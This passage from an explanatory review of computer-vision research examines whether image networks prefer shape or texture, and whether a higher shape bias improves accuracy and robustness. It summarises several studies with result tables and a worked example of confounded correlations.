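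The configural score correlates with the shape bias at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylised images raised the shape bias considerably but barely changed the configural score, and so did adversarial training, which uses tiny image changes designed to fool the network. A network can therefore learn to prefer the shape parent without getting much better at using the arrangement of parts.

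### Separate images for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues also decided against combining two cues in one picture. Their dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has 20 classes with 300 images each. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as clock, hourglass and iPod, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral.

For a shape image, a program finds the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranges them without a visible grid. The researchers then removed faulty images by hand, although they report that their conclusions hold without this step.

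People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. ImageNet-trained CNNs, choosing from all 1,000 labels, averaged 46% for shapes and 63% for textures. These accuracies are far higher than those on the standard set, so a wrong answer is less likely to be caused by an unclear image.

The figures of 46% and 63% measure how well CNNs can use each cue where that cue is most informative. The difference between them doesn't show that CNNs prefer texture or rely on it more. The two groups of images also differ in their classes and in how much they resemble photographs. The shape images are line drawings of clocks and hourglasses, and the texture images are coloured pieces of strawberries and cheetahs.

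Kim and colleagues scored the networks with their rank-based sensitivities to shape and texture. By this measure, ResNet-50 is almost evenly balanced, with a texture preference of 49%, compared with 77% on the standard set. Their main results for groups of networks are:

| Networks | Result on REFINED-BIAS | Result on the standard set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50s trained on mixed or partly masked images | More sensitive to both cues; preference shifts to shape | Preference shifts to shape |
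| ResNet-50s with adversarial training | No more sensitive to either cue; no significant shift | Large shift to shape |
| Swin and CMT, transformers that first combine nearby details | More sensitive to shape than ViT | Swin less shape-oriented than ViT, CMT little different |
| DINOv2 and OpenCLIP | Significant shape preference in all six networks | No clear shape preference in OpenCLIP |
| ResNets stored with fewer bits per number | Less sensitive to both cues; preference shifts to texture | Preference shifts to shape |

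In both the adversarial training and visual anagram results, shape bias rose without any sign that the networks had become better at recognising shapes. Storing a network less precisely also raised its shape bias, but lowered its sensitivity to shape.

When a conflict test and a test of ability disagree, Kim and colleagues treat the disagreement as a failure of the standard cue-conflict set. But both tests can be accurate, since the effect of adversarial training may only be to weaken the influence of texture.

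Kim and colleagues judged each benchmark by whether networks with shape-focused training moved towards shape, and the suppression test of Burgert and colleagues failed this check. The check has a similar weakness, because training can change which cue wins without changing how much accuracy a network loses when one is missing. The expected pattern also depended on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues included classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the preferences became mixed and statistically insignificant.

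### Shape information in the inner layers

A network can also extract information that its answers don't reflect. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of AlexNet's last convolutional stage, and these classifiers correctly named the shape category of most held-out conflict images. AlexNet itself, after ordinary training with random crops, named it in only 16.4% of the images.

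This gap fits ConvNeXt-L's results, since a network that recognises shapes without texture must carry shape information that loses out in a conflict.

However, the added classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on conflict images with the shape as the correct answer. They could detect any trace of shape in the responses, including traces that AlexNet's own final layers don't use. Their success doesn't show whether AlexNet uses shape information on ordinary photographs. Testing that would require erasing the shape information from the inner layer and measuring how much accuracy the network loses on those photographs.

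## Does a higher shape bias bring better accuracy or robustness?

Training on stylised images can raise a network's shape bias, its accuracy and its robustness to damaged photographs. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gains in accuracy and robustness to the higher shape bias. Later experiments changed shape bias and the style of the training images separately, and most of the robustness seems to come from training on varied images.

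### The original results

Geirhos and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three others trained on Stylized-ImageNet, where the style of a painting replaces each photograph's texture. The first was trained only on stylised images, and the second on stylised and ordinary images together. The third was a copy of the second that was fine-tuned, or trained further, on ordinary images.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error (lower is better) |
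|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.18% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.72% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

ImageNet accuracy is the share of 50,000 test photographs for which the network's top label is correct. The best result is 0.59 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, or about 295 more photographs labeled correctly.

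For the detection score, each network became part of a program that draws a rectangle around every object in a photograph and names the object. A rectangle counts as correct if its name is right and its overlap with the true rectangle is more than 50%. The overlap is the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two squares 100 pixels wide, one shifted sideways by 25 pixels, share 7,500 of 12,500 pixels, or 60%. The score is higher when the program finds more objects with fewer false alarms, and it is averaged over the classes.

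The corruption error uses ImageNet-C, with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. For each kind $c$, it compares the network's error rates $E$ with AlexNet's:

$$CE_c=100\cdot\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The reported figure is the mean over the 15 kinds. A value of 76.7 means roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

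The largest gains in accuracy and robustness came in different networks. The network with the lowest corruption error was less accurate than the ordinary network on undamaged photographs. Fine-tuning made it more accurate but removed more than half of its gain in robustness.

The network trained only on stylised images, with a shape bias of 81%, did no better than the ordinary one on any of the three measures. Its error was lower with noise and low contrast, but much higher with changed brightness, JPEG compression and two of the four kinds of blur. Geirhos and colleagues don't report a shape bias for the other two networks. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs may have moved the last network back towards texture, as retraining on ImageNet did with CLIP, so we can't tell from these results whether the most accurate network preferred shape.

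It also had more training than the ordinary network, which was the standard published version. It started from weights already trained on ImageNet, then made 45 passes through both collections, followed by 60 through the ordinary photographs. These extra passes might explain part of the small gain of 0.59 points.

### Raising shape bias without stylisation

If shape bias makes networks robust, raising it in other ways should also make them robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) using edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. Edge maps keep the contours and remove the texture.

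They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using edge maps, stylised photographs, stylised edge maps, or an even blend of a stylised edge map and its original photograph. Another network trained on edge maps first and stylised photographs later. All of these networks trained on ordinary photographs in a second stage. Every network classified about 87% of undamaged photographs correctly, so differences in their accuracy on damaged photographs don't simply reflect differences in general accuracy.

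The table below gives the shape and texture answers for 100 cue-conflict images, from which one can calculate the shape bias. The last column is accuracy on ImageNet-C.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
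| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Blend of stylised edges and photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on damaged photographs. The network trained on the blend had the highest accuracy on those photographs, with far fewer shape answers than the edge-map network. A weaker response to texture doesn't explain the robustness either, because the two networks gave almost the same number of texture answers but differed in accuracy by 17 points.

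Mummadi and colleagues measure a network's preference for shape mainly by its number of shape answers. This ranks the edge-map network above the one trained on stylised photographs, while the usual ratio reverses that order. The edge-map network scores far above the ordinary network on both measures but is no more robust, so their conclusion holds either way.

A test of one hundred images is small, but larger tests gave similar results. When ResNet-50 was tested on 400 cue-conflict images, training with edge maps raised the number of shape answers from 65 to 164, but accuracy on damaged photographs fell from 58.0% to 52.2%. Training with stylised photographs gave fewer shape answers (141) but raised that accuracy to 78.2%.

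Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation helps because it makes the training images more varied while keeping them fairly close to natural photographs. Taking styles from other photographs in the same 20 classes worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings.

They also froze an ordinary network's filters and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift the filters' responses. Retraining on blurred photographs raised accuracy on blurred photographs from 43.0% to 77.3%. This suggests that the ordinary network already had useful features but gave them too little weight, though it isn't a fair test of robustness to unfamiliar damage.

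The edge-map result shows that a higher shape bias isn't enough for robustness, but it doesn't rule out that using shape can help. A network trained on thin, sharp lines may come to depend on them, and noise and blur both damage such lines.

### Different kinds of damage

Whether shape or texture is the safer cue also depends on how the photograph has been altered. *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2024) compares two ResNet-50s trained on 64 animal classes and 64 classes of man-made objects. The researchers replaced about half of one network's training images with edge drawings or similar maps, and half of the other's with shuffled patches, which keep texture but destroy the overall shape.

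| Damage | Shape-trained network | Texture-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 23.4% |
| Frost | 46.4% | 33.9% |
| Pixelation | 55.7% | 47.2% |
| Defocus blur | 42.4% | 42.7% |
| Zoom blur | 44.2% | 50.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6% | 60.5% |

The shape-trained network was more accurate on ten of the 15 kinds of damage. The texture-trained one did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends the picture. The study reports average accuracies of 45.6% for the shape-trained network and 41.3% for the texture-trained one, although its 15 separate results average 46.8% and 42.0%. Either way, the shape-trained network is ahead by four to five percentage points.

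Qiu and colleagues attribute the exceptions to blur and bending changing shape more than texture. That makes sense for bending, but blur also removes fine texture, and blurring the training images raised the shape bias of other networks. The problem with blur may be a reliance on sharp edges, which Geirhos and colleagues give as part of the reason their stylised network did poorly on blurred images. A network that prefers coarse form might handle blur better, even though the shape bias would count a preference for either sharp edges or coarse form as "shape".

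A preference for shape also suits some sets of classes better than others. Qiu and colleagues trained separate networks on shape images and texture images, then tested each on the kind of image it was trained on. For animals, texture was slightly more useful, with 74% correct against 69% for shape on undamaged images and 28% against 25% on damaged ones. For man-made objects, shape was more useful, with 71% correct against 62% for texture on undamaged images and 34% against 19% on damaged ones.

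### Better on sketches, worse on photographs

Hermann and colleagues raised ResNet-50's shape bias without stylisation, by distorting the training photographs and using larger crops. They also tested each network on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's classes and on Stylized-ImageNet. Each row adds to the training in the row above:

| Training | Shape bias | Photographs | Sketches | Stylised images |
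|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| + blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| + more distortion, longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy fell by 5.5 points on photographs and rose by 8.1 on sketches. Colour distortion alone accounted for 5.7 points of the gain on sketches, but for only about six of the 43 points by which shape bias rose. Sketches have little colour, so learning not to depend on it may have been enough to produce that gain. Between the third row and the last, shape bias rose by another 26 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 on sketches and fell by 4.8 on photographs.

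Shape bias can increase without reducing accuracy. When Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on labeled images with SimCLR's distortions, its shape bias nearly doubled and its accuracy rose slightly, from 75.8% to 76.3%. The accuracy loss in the table may therefore come from the particular changes to the training. For instance, small random crops make the images more varied, so training without them could reduce accuracy regardless of shape bias.

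In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations, then tested each model on 17 sets of altered images. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually improved on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, but fell on images with noise, blur and similar damage. The improvement on style changes is partly circular, because shape bias is measured on the cue-conflict images, which are also one of the five style sets.

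Some augmentations improved accuracy on both original and altered images. For example, stretching the images unevenly raised accuracy from 89.1% to 94.9% on the originals and from 38.9% to 43.0% on the altered sets. But the augmented training sets were twice the size of the baseline set, so the extra images may have contributed to the gains. Comparisons among the 39 networks avoid this problem.

### Correlations across many networks

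Large comparisons disagree on whether accuracy rises or falls with shape bias. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, tested 624 networks of many architectures and found a correlation of 0.45 between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy, which means that shape bias accounts for about 20% of the variation in accuracy.

They also measured how much shape and texture affect a network's second-to-last layer. They presented pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and correlated each unit's responses to the first image with those to the second. Averaging over the units gives $\rho_{\text{shape}}$, and pairs with the same texture but different shapes give $\rho_{\text{texture}}$. The estimated share of units for a factor $f$ is

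$$\text{share}_f=\frac{e^{\rho_f}}{e^{\rho_{\text{shape}}}+e^{\rho_{\text{texture}}}+e^{1}}$$

The last term covers everything other than shape and texture. With correlations of 0.2 for shape and 0.4 for texture, shape gets 22.5% of the units and texture gets 27.5%, so shape has 45% of the units assigned to either cue. This percentage had a correlation of 0.57 with ImageNet accuracy and 0.66 with the ordinary shape bias. Oliveira and colleagues also found that networks with more shape units had fewer texture units, but the formula itself causes part of this trade-off, because the shares must add up to 100%.

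The correlation between shape bias and accuracy varied by model family. It was 0.78 among ResNeXt networks, but 0.22 and not statistically significant among vision transformers of the ViT family.

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ImageNet and two related test sets. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias had a moderate positive correlation with accuracy on sketches, artistic renditions and stylised images, but no significant correlation with robustness to image damage.

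Among the adversarially trained networks, by contrast, accuracy on the sketch and rendition tests peaked at a shape bias of around 50%. Pooling them with the other networks would hide both patterns. Kim and colleagues likewise find that whether a higher shape bias goes with higher or lower accuracy depends on the benchmark and on what varies between the networks.

Four invented networks show how the positive and negative correlations can both be right:

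| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 20% | 70% |
| Small, strong distortions | 40% | 66% |
| Large, ordinary training | 40% | 80% |
| Large, strong distortions | 60% | 76% |

Across all four networks, shape bias and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.39. Within each size, however, the distortions raise shape bias by 20 points and lower accuracy by four. The overall correlation is positive because the larger network's size raises both values. In this example, shape bias itself need not affect accuracy.

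Real collections of networks differ in more ways than this. In Oliveira and colleagues' study, for instance, the network with the highest accuracy and the highest shape bias was a very large EfficientNet trained with additional unlabelled photographs. Either its size or the extra data could have raised both scores. Gavrikov and Keuper compared networks with the same architecture, which rules out architecture as an explanation but not differences in training.

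### Testing for a cause

Researchers can change a network's shape bias only indirectly, usually by changing the training images, and that change may affect robustness independently of shape bias. A better experiment would keep the images the same and change only what the network learns from them.

Conflict images make it possible to test whether shape bias itself improves robustness, because each image can be labelled by its shape or its texture. One network would train on the shape labels and another on the texture labels, with the same images and the same amount of training. Both would also train on ordinary photographs so that they could be compared at similar accuracy. If the shape-labelled network then did better on damaged photographs, the variety of the images couldn't explain the difference. Repeating the training several times would show whether the difference exceeds chance, and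 reporting each kind of damage separately would keep a gain on noise from hiding a loss on blur.

In Li and colleagues' experiment with mixed labels, ResNet-50 did better on sketches after training on conflict images labeled by shape than after training on the same images labeled by texture. Learning to name the shape seems to have helped by a few points on sketches, while the varied images alone made little difference.
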